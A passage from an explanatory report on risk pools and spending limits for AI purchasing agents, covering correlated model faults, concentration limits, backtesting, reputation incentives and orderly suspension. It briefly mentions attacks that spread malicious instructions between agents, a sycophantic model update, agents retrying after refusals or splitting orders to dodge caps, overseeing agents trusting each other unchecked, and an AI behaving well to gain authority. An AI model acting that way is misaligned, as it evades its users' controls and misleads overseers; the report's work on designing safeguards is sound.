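In the example, a is $50 and b is $1,500. Suppose a common fault occurs in 0.5% of months, or about once in 17 years. The standard deviation of the loss per agent is $115 with 100 agents and $104 with 1,000, and it stays above $102 however many agents there are. Without the common fault, it would be $50 with 100 agents, $16 with 1,000, and close to zero in a very large pool.

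The common fault adds only about $7 a month to the average loss per agent, so a pool could charge nearly the right price and still go bankrupt. The usual safety margins don't help much either. The pool's 99% value at risk is about $95,000, because the fault is too rare to affect that figure. A fund three standard deviations above the average would hold about $368,000, enough to pay users 25 cents on the dollar when the fault occurred.

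Nobody has the data to estimate q for agents. The possible size of the loss is easier to calculate, because a pool can add up the exposure of every agent that shares a model, a tool or an operator.

### How concentrated are the models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The largest of the three must therefore supply at least 27%, so a fault in all of its models could reach nearly as many agents as the defect in the example. These percentages count deployments, not the money they control, so the share of spending at risk could be higher or lower.

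Trout and colleagues point out that each provider sells several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup is most useful when the main model stops responding. If the model keeps working but orders the wrong steel, the software gets no signal to switch.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

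Using several providers protects a pool only if their models fail on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

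Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A pool that grouped agents by provider would have treated those two as separate risks.

Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, and the measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. But the models also made similar decisions in a simulated job market, where 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the firms' choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may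 not all be error. Still, if one model accepts a false invoice, most of the others may well accept it too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) also measured how closely models' errors match, using forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors, whereas it would remove 67% if the errors were independent.

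The 0.77 correlation probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even though they share no particular misunderstanding. The human figures also come from different questions.

Neither study tested agents that spend money, and the models are old by late-2026 standards. Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer models to be more varied. Using several providers should reduce the risk of a common fault, but a pool shouldn't treat failures of agents from different providers as independent.

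### Updates, attacks and shared services

A provider can introduce a fault into thousands of agents by updating the model they run on. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic. A purchasing agent with the same problem might accept every extra a supplier suggested. Each order could stay below its cap, so the caps alone would not reveal the fault.

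Users may not know about an update. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, notes that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice. It adds that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some systems.

Attackers can exploit the same uniformity. Researchers found a weakness that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, and others have shown that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next. Trout and colleagues report that attacks that could hit agents everywhere have so far only been demonstrated, and none has caused a major loss.

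That record may not last, because copies of an agent make an attack more profitable. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find a trick that defeats a particular model. A thief wouldn't spend that to steal $5,000 from one agent, but might steal $5 million by using the same trick on 1,000 of them. The chance of a common fault can therefore rise as more agents use the same model, which makes a large pool riskier than the variance formula suggests.

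Agents that run on different models may still share other services in the chain Gong describes, such as data suppliers, wallet operators and cloud companies. Trout and colleagues estimate that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. A cloud failure would mostly stop agents from buying, so the losses would come from late deliveries. An error in a shared price feed could be worse, because the agents would keep buying at the wrong price.

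The payment firm is probably the most dangerous shared service, because it enforces the caps. If a software error stopped it from checking limits, every agent that used it would lose its cap at once. The pool calculation is based on $5,000 of exposure per agent, which would then be too low.

### Agents that react to each other

Agents can also cause a large loss together even if none of them is faulty. Suppose a rumour of a steel shortage leads 1,000 purchasing agents to order early. Their orders push up the price, which makes the shortage look real, so they order more. If each agent has a $10,000 daily cap, together they could commit $10 million in a day without any of them exceeding its limit. When the rumour proved false, their users would be left with overpriced steel.

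Stock markets have had similar episodes, in which trading programs reacted to each other and prices collapsed within minutes. For AI agents, the evidence is mostly experimental. In one study described by Trout and colleagues, two agents received the same scam and both recognised it. They then relied on each other's agreement instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. Trout and colleagues guess that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

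Testing agents one at a time will not reveal simultaneous failures. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that when agents deal with strangers on the open internet, failures appear across whole populations of agents, and no single firm has the means to control them.

### What have financial regulators done?

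Regulators have identified many of these risks but can't yet measure them. The Financial Stability Board warned that financial firms that rely on the same models could behave alike and worsen a market crisis. In October 2025 it said that dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets were particularly hard to monitor, partly because data were scarce.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers about advanced AI in August 2026. The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarised his letter as calling for resilience among critical outside suppliers. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, quotes him asking firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". His main concern was cyberattacks on the financial system rather than agents that make purchases,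 but a pool for agents would face the same kind of event.

The Financial Stability Board published final guidance in October with 12 recommended practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The June draft described the practices as a menu for financial firms, not an international standard. Anyone who runs a pool for agents will therefore have to set its concentration limits without much help from regulators.

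### Adding up exposure by operator and by model

The most useful remedy is to limit the pool's total exposure to each operator and each model version. The table divides the 1,000 agents among four operators and three models. Suppose the pool accepts at most $1.5 million of exposure to any one operator or model.

| Operator | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.25 million | $0.25 million | $0 | $1.5 million |
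| Second | $0.75 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $1.5 million |
| Third | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $0.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Fourth | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | $0.75 million |
| Total | $2.75 million | $1.25 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Every operator is within the limit, but model A exceeds it by $1.25 million, or 250 agents. Models B and C have room for 150 of those agents. The other 100 would need a fourth model, smaller budgets or another source of cover.

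The limit can increase ordinary losses if model A is the safest. Suppose agents on the other models fail in 2% of months instead of 1%. Moving 250 agents to those models would then add $12,500 a month to the average loss. If a fault stops every agent on model A in 0.5% of months, the move would also save an average of $6,250 a month. The pool would therefore pay a net $6,250 a month to reduce its worst loss from $2.75 million to $1.5 million. That may be sensible if the larger loss would bankrupt it.

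The pool also needs a record of which version each agent uses, so operators would have to report every change. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and tools. Because versions from one provider can share a defect, the pool should set a separate, higher limit for each provider.

### Surcharges and staggered updates

A surcharge is more flexible than a fixed limit. The pool could accept all 550 agents on model A if their operators posted another $1.25 million in total, or about $2,270 per agent. At the earlier rate of 1 cent a month per dollar, this would cost about $23 a month per agent. Switching to a model that fails twice as often would cost an average of $50 a month in extra losses, so operators would probably keep model A and pay the surcharge. They might reasonably complain about paying more because others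 chose the same safe model.

Staggered updates limit the damage from a new version. If operators first give it to 5% of the agents, the pool loses at most $250,000 even if all of them fail. But a short trial is likely to miss rare defects. If the update gives each agent a 1% chance of failing on any working day, a week's trial with 50 agents has a 92% chance of producing at least one failure. If the daily chance is 0.1%, that figure falls to 22%, and the other 950 agents will probably get the update before anyone sees the problem.

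Staggering an update has a serious drawback when the update fixes a security flaw. The 950 agents still waiting for it remain open to attack, and thieves may find the flaw by studying the update. Operators should therefore install urgent security fixes faster than ordinary improvements, and accept some risk that a rushed fix introduces a new fault.

### Who covers the loss that remains?

A pool can exclude common faults and pay only for separate failures. Insurers already exclude large outages at model providers and keep coverage limits low, which Trout and colleagues consider crude but effective while the market is young. The exclusion keeps the pool solvent, but users bear the whole $1.5 million loss. It can also lead to disputes about whether 40 failures in one month had the same cause.

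A simpler rule would cap the pool's total payments at, say, $150,000 a month, whatever the cause. Separate failures would almost never reach that amount. In a month with the 30% defect, each user would receive 10 cents on the dollar, without an argument about what went wrong.

The pool could buy reinsurance for the other $1.35 million. With a 0.5% monthly chance of the fault, the average cost would be $6,750 a month, or less than $7 per agent. If the reinsurer had to keep the full $1.35 million available for this pool alone, at a cost of 1 cent per dollar each month, the total would rise to about $20 per agent. The reinsurer could charge less if it also covered storms and earthquakes, because the same capital could back all three.

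That saving depends on the reinsurer not covering too many agents. If it reinsured 1,000 similar pools that relied on the same model, one defect could cost it $1.35 billion. Private insurers as a whole could probably survive that loss, since it is far below the roughly $50 billion at which Trout and colleagues would turn to the government.

### One fault, one repair

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the provider can repair or halt it for everyone at once. If 1,000 firms had each built their own purchasing software and all made a similar mistake, each firm would need its own repair. Trout and colleagues call rapid repair an underappreciated benefit of AI, since developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and old weaknesses have less time to build up.

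Rare faults can also be found sooner when many companies share a model. A fault that spoils one order in 100,000 would affect a single manufacturer about once in 21 years, but it would affect one of 1,000 manufacturers about once a week. If the first victim reports the fault and the provider fixes it, most of the others avoid any loss.

The faster a provider stops faulty agents, the less money they lose. Suppose a defect makes 300 agents waste $500 an hour each until each has lost $5,000. If the provider stops them after two hours, the total loss is $300,000 instead of $1.5 million. If it takes 10 hours, stopping them saves nothing. OpenAI took a week to reverse its GPT-4o update, which would have been far too slow here, although that update changed behaviour gradually and wasn't an obvious emergency.

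The provider may not see the fault, because it usually doesn't know what the agents are buying. Each payment firm can see orders, but only those from its own customers. Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate whole groups of agents when their behaviour became abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Firms would have to share information that they currently keep separate. A false alarm would also be expensive, since it could leave 1,000 manufacturers without parts.

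Central repair therefore works well against faults that spread slowly, but poorly against a thief who attacks every agent in the same hour. Against such an attack, the manufacturer has to rely on protection that doesn't shrink when other users make claims. Its own spending cap qualifies if the payment firm's controls keep working. The operator's $4,000 of collateral qualifies only if an independent firm holds it for this manufacturer alone. If 300 users shared a single $100,000 deposit, a fault that hit them all would leave each with about $333.

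## When should a limit be raised, cut or suspended?

The manufacturer's $10,000 cap is based on guesses about how often its agent fails and how much a failure costs. After a few months of orders, the firm can compare those guesses with the results. Banks have long done this for their trading losses, but their method depends on seeing a few bad days a year, and a good agent may go much longer without a failure.

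### How banks check a 99% model

Each day, a bank that uses its own risk model estimates a trading loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. In a check called backtesting, the bank counts the exceptions, or days when it lost more than the estimate, over 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model should produce two or three. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* divides the results into three zones and raises the multiplier used to set the bank's required capital as the number of exceptions rises.

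| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, and the supervisor may ban the model |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows why no single cut-off would work well. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone by bad luck. A model that covers only 98% of days produces twice as many exceptions as it should, but has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. Ten exceptions are much stronger evidence of a faulty model, because an accurate one would produce that many in only about 0.03% of years.

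After five exceptions in 250 days, the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70, which is roughly enough to correct the model. Five exceptions suggest 98% coverage, and if losses follow a normal distribution, about 13% more capital would restore 99% coverage (1.50 × 1.13 ≈ 1.70). An agent's losses are usually either zero or large, so such a small adjustment would not correct its limit.

One of the Committee's rules does suit agents. If a bank can't calculate its loss or its estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception. The manufacturer should likewise not count a day as clean if nobody checked that day's orders.

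### Too few failures to count

The firm can't backtest a cap directly, because the payment firm blocks any order that would exceed it. The firm can only test the failure rate used to set the cap. Suppose the operator says its agent buys the wrong thing once in 5,000 orders, or about once a year. The table shows how often the agent would make no wrong purchases if the true rate were the same or worse.

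| True failure rate | No failures in 250 orders | No failures in 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 90% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | Almost never |

If the firm applied the Basel zones to 250 orders, an agent that failed ten times as often as the operator claimed would stay in the green zone more than 99.9% of the time. A full year of orders would probably expose that agent, but not one that failed twice as often as claimed, which would have at most one failure in about 41% of years.

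Serious faults are even harder to judge from an agent's record. An agent that has a serious fault in 2% of months has a 78% chance of going a year without one. If the rate is 4%, the chance is still 61%.

### Blocked attempts, disputes and near misses

The firm can learn faster by counting events that are more common than failures. If the agent tries to exceed a cap or pay an unapproved supplier once in 100 orders, the firm will see about four blocked attempts in a month of 400 orders. It could investigate any month with eight or more. At the normal rate, this would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the rate doubled, the firm would have a 55% chance of noticing within a month, or 91% if it tripled. The Basel test takes a year to reach a similar chance (56%) of detecting a doubling of exceptions.

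Blocked attempts are useful only if they tend to have the same causes as real failures, and they don't reveal wrong purchases that stay within the cap. Disputed orders can reveal those purchases, but the disputes may come weeks later. Near misses, such as a wrong order that staff cancel before it ships, are closest to real failures, but the number found depends on how carefully staff look. A fall in near misses may mean only that staff have stopped looking. Blocked attempts may also fall because the agent is splitting its orders to stay below the cap.

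An agent may also keep trying after a refusal, as some models did in Chen's tests, so the firm should count each blocked order once and record the retries separately.

The firm can also test the agent with fake invoices. If the agent pays none of 100, then by the 3/n bound it would pay less than 3% of similar fake invoices. That bound is still uncomfortably high, but the firm could establish it in a few days without losing any money.

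### Raising a limit after a good record

A good record usually justifies only a small increase. In the earlier best-cap example, halving the monthly chance of a serious fault from 2% to 1% would raise the best cap from $10,000 to only about $14,000. The firm would need 25 years without a serious fault to be confident that the chance was that low.

The increase should also apply only to the kinds of orders in the agent's record. If the firm wants the agent to start buying machines, it could let the agent choose the first few while a person approves each payment, then raise the cap for machines alone.

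A larger budget shouldn't loosen the other controls. In Chen's system, the dollar threshold for small payments stays the same no matter how much of the reserve remains. Otherwise, a large refund could be treated as routine and skip approval just because the reserve was large.

Card issuers face a deliberate version of this problem, called bust-out fraud. A borrower opens several cards, makes small purchases and pays every bill on time, so the issuers raise the limits. The borrower then spends up to the limit on every card at once and disappears. Someone who started with five $2,000 limits and built each up to $15,000 could take $75,000 instead of $10,000. The loss can exceed the combined limits, because the borrower may pay off the cards from an empty account and spend the restored credit before the payments fail.

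An operator could do the same with an agent, having it complete small jobs well until customers trust it with large ones. Customers can at least avoid the failed-payment trick by restoring an agent's budget only after a promised refund has arrived.

### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

Gatta and colleagues model this temptation. In their model, an operator's reputation consists of its average score and the depth of the record behind that score, which together determine how much of its customers' money it handles. In each period, the operator either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee f on each dollar handled, less the cost of providing good service. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of all the money it is then handling, and pays a fixed cost to restart under a new identity with almost no reputation.

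A better reputation gives the operator more future fees to lose, which discourages cheating, but it also puts more money within reach. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if:

θ > f / (1 − β)

Here β is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. The left side is the one-time amount the operator can take from each dollar it handles. The right side is the value today of earning the fee on that dollar every period from now on.

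The paper's baseline values are θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. If β is 0.95, the future fees are worth $1.20 per dollar handled, more than the 70 cents the operator could steal, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. If β is 0.9, the fees are worth 60 cents, less than the operator could steal. An operator handling $10,000 would then gain $1,000 by cheating, before the cost of restarting, and one handling $100,000 would gain $10,000. If restarting costs $5,000, the operator would stay honest at $10,000 but cheat once it had grown to $100,000.

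The condition shows only whether the temptation to cheat rises with reputation, but whether cheating is profitable also depends on the cost of a new identity and any stake the operator forfeits. The table applies the paper's formula for slowly changing reputations. It assumes that β is 0.9 and that a stake costs the operator 3% of its value per period. Restart costs and volumes are percentages of the most business an operator could attract, and the stake is a percentage of the money it currently handles.

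| Restart cost | Stake | Volume above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Any volume |
| 5% | None | 45% |
| 10% | None | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 69% |
| 5% | 10% | Cheating never pays |

In this example, reputation gives no protection if a new identity costs nothing. A modest stake has a large effect because it grows with the volume, while the cost of restarting stays the same.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, including cases where reputations change faster. The results nearly matched the formula when a reputation moved 0.1% of the way from its old value to its new one each period, and diverged from it as that rate rose towards 20%. The range of reputations at which operators gained by cheating was generally narrower when stakes were larger or operators were more patient.

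Forcing a cheating operator to restart under a new identity generally deterred cheating better than letting it keep its old identity with a lower score. An operator that keeps its old identity also keeps its accumulated record, so it can recover its business sooner. A marketplace that only posts a bad review may therefore be too lenient.

### Side effects of a stake

A stake also makes honest work less profitable, which changes the condition for temptation. Let κ be the stake per dollar handled and a the cost per period of locking up a dollar. Temptation now grows with reputation if:

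(θ − κ)(1 − β) > f − aκ

If a is larger than 1 − β, raising the stake makes this condition easier to meet, so a highly reputable operator may find cheating more attractive than with a smaller stake. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations change slowly, a larger stake never makes cheating worthwhile where it wasn't before, provided honest work still earns more than the stake costs. They don't settle what happens when the stake costs more than the fee.

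This effect is probably minor for most operators. At the earlier cost of 1 cent a month per dollar, it appears only if the operator values next month's dollar at more than 99 cents today. An operator that patient has little reason to cheat, because it values its future fees so highly.

The stake's effect on quality matters more. In a version of the model where operators never cheat, a larger stake never increases their effort and may reduce it, because it makes extra business less profitable. Effort also tends to fall as an operator's score rises, since each further improvement brings a smaller gain. A customer should therefore ask for the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

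These results come from illustrative values, and Gatta and colleagues suggest testing the model on data from real agent markets. The model also applies only to someone who weighs honesty against cheating. It fits an anonymous operator paid in digital currency much better than a registered company that customers can sue. It would also fit an AI model that behaved well in order to gain more authority. That AI's clean record would be weak evidence of how it would act with a larger limit.

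The threat of losing a stake, or the future fees that a good reputation brings, can deter an agent from theft but won't stop it from misreading an invoice. For such errors, a good record is useful only as evidence of accuracy, and the operator's incentives matter because they affect how carefully it tests and supervises the agent.

A higher limit may therefore require a larger bond. If the manufacturer doubled the limit to $20,000, a dishonest operator could steal twice as much, and the bond needed to deter that theft would double too.

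### Which changes should reset a limit?

A track record describes a particular agent doing a particular job. If the agent or the job changes, the firm should lower the limit until it has new evidence, though some changes affect only part of the job.

| Change | What the old record still shows | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How well the outside controls and suppliers work | Lower the cap until the new version has passed tests |
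| New tool, such as signing contracts | How the agent uses its existing tools | Keep the old cap and give the new tool a small one |
| New merchant | How the agent handles routine orders | Set a small cap for that merchant |
| Changed task | Very little if the goods or instructions are different | Treat it as a new agent |

After a model change, the firm could give the old record less weight. A year of 4,800 clean orders puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.06%. If the firm counts only a quarter of those orders, or 1,200, the bound rises to 0.25%, or up to one failure a month. But the firm can't determine from the old record whether a quarter is the right weight.

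The firm can test a new version by replaying old orders rather than guessing how it will behave. It saves the requests, quotes and web pages that the old version received, gives them to the new version and compares the choices, without letting the new version pay. If the new version makes the right choice on all 4,800 orders, it has a comparable record for orders of that kind. If it differs on ten, a person needs to review only those ten. Replay is especially useful when the operator changes models every four months, because a full reset each time would keep the agent in a permanent trial period.

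Replay doesn't include attacks that nobody has tried yet, and it can't show how a supplier would have responded to a different order. The new version could therefore start with a daily cap of $6,000, a little above its normal spending, and return to $10,000 after a month without unexplained warnings.

These adjustments work only if the user knows that the agent has changed. The contract should require the operator to report new versions and tools in advance, and the payment firm should lower the cap automatically when it receives the report.

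### Margin calls in March 2020 and 2022

A limit may also have to change because conditions have become riskier for everyone. Clearing houses raise margin in such conditions, which can hurt members that have done nothing wrong.

During the market turmoil at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, total initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March 2020. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO report that it rose by more than 300% for share trading but only about 20% for interest rate swaps and currency products. Calls to members for variation margin peaked at $140 billion on March 9, according to Markets Media's *Further policy work needed on margin practices*.

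The 2022 shock was concentrated in energy and other commodities. The ECB (2022) reports that the benchmark European gas price was 12 times its early 2021 level by March 7 and 18 times by late August. At ICE Clear Europe, a London clearing house, initial margin rates on natural gas rose sixfold between January and April, according to Bank Underground's *There is all the difference in the world* (2023). Some clearing members charged their own clients even more. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing Commodity Markets and Financial Stability* puts the peak increase in margin at EU and UK commodity clearing houses at €18 billion on the day Russia invaded Ukraine and €29 billion in August.

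Even a firm with a sound hedge could run short of cash. When gas prices rose, a producer that had sold futures to lock in a price held more valuable gas, but it couldn't sell that gas for months and had to pay margin on the futures immediately. BIS describes several weeks in which intraday margin calls for hundreds of millions of dollars became customary. Some traders reportedly hedged much less, and several governments set up emergency funding.

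Margin is procyclical when it rises in a crisis, which can make the crisis worse. A clearing house can smooth the increases, but only by requiring more margin in quiet times or accepting a greater chance of a shortfall. EU rules, for example, let clearing houses add a buffer of at least 25% to margins and allow members to use it up when margins rise sharply.

### The 2025 recommendations

The ten proposals that BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO published in January 2025 mainly aim to make margin increases easier to predict, and they don't cap the size of an increase. They recommend that clearing houses give members tools that calculate margin under stressed conditions. In the survey behind the proposals, 82% of clearing houses offered a margin calculator, but only 14% of those let users test stressed scenarios.

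Clearing houses should also publish how much margin rises compared with volatility, and balance coverage, cost and responsiveness when they review their models. They should decide in advance which staff may override a model and in what circumstances, and review each override afterwards. Of the clearing houses surveyed, 42% had overridden their models since 2020.

In May, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) proposed adding most of these ideas to existing guidance and disclosures. Under the draft, clearing houses would report their largest margin increases over one business day and over 20 business days, for both the previous three months and the previous 12 months (Regulation Tomorrow, *CPMI-IOSCO consult on updated guidance and public disclosures to implement initial margin*, 2026).

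The derivatives industry has objected to parts of this plan. ISDA's *Paper on Proposal 6 of BCBS CPMI IOSCO Report on Margin Transparency* points out that a one-year window would leave out both 2020 and 2022, so members would see useful figures only after the next crisis. This objection is strong because records from calm markets are a poor guide to what happens in a crisis. The clearing houses' trade association has also warned that compulsory templates could mislead members (Srinivasan, 2026, *CCP Global urges regulators to balance margin transparency with risk management*).

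Operators of agents could face a similar squeeze. If a fault appeared in a widely used model, an operator with 1,000 agents might have to double the collateral behind each from $4,000 to $8,000, and raise $4 million overnight. Cutting the agents' caps would be gentler, because it reduces exposure immediately without requiring anyone to raise cash. Operators and users should know in advance which events will trigger a cut, how large it will be and who can order it.

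### Suspending an agent without stranding its purchases

A sudden cut can also cause losses. For example, the manufacturer's agent might pay a $2,000 deposit on an $8,000 machine, with the other $6,000 due at 5 p.m. If staff discover at 2 p.m. that the agent has paid an unrelated invoice twice, and they block every payment, the firm loses the deposit and perhaps the machine it needs.

An orderly suspension avoids this in three steps:

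1. The payment firm blocks all new commitments at once, including renewals and orders by sub-agents.
2. A person lists the agent's unfinished purchases and decides which to complete, cancel or hold.
3. Someone finds the cause of the fault before the agent can spend again.

The agent can keep working in the meantime as long as it can't commit money. With Chen's safe alternatives, it could still look up prices and draft orders for a person to approve. Staff would have to block small payments separately, because Chen's system normally lets them through without charge.

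Completing the machine purchase adds nothing to the firm's exposure if the full $8,000 counted against the cap when the agent placed the order. The $2,000 deposit is gone either way, so the decision depends on the remaining $6,000. If the machine is the right one, the firm pays $6,000 for something worth $8,000 and gains $2,000. If it is the wrong one and the firm can resell it for 60% of the price, the firm recovers $4,800 and loses another $1,200. Completing the purchase is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 37.5% chance that the machine is the right one. A person can usually find out whether it is by comparing the order with the original request.

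If staff suspect theft, they should stop every payment and cancel the agent's credentials, even if this means losing deposits. The thief may have arranged a payment that looks safe, and sorting through unfinished orders first gives the thief more time.

The operator shouldn't decide alone when the agent may resume, because it may lose fees each day the agent is idle. The manufacturer should restart the agent at a reduced cap once somebody has explained the fault and tested the repair on the orders that went wrong. If nobody can explain the fault, the manufacturer should keep approving each purchase itself, since a few weeks without errors would be poor evidence that the fault had gone.
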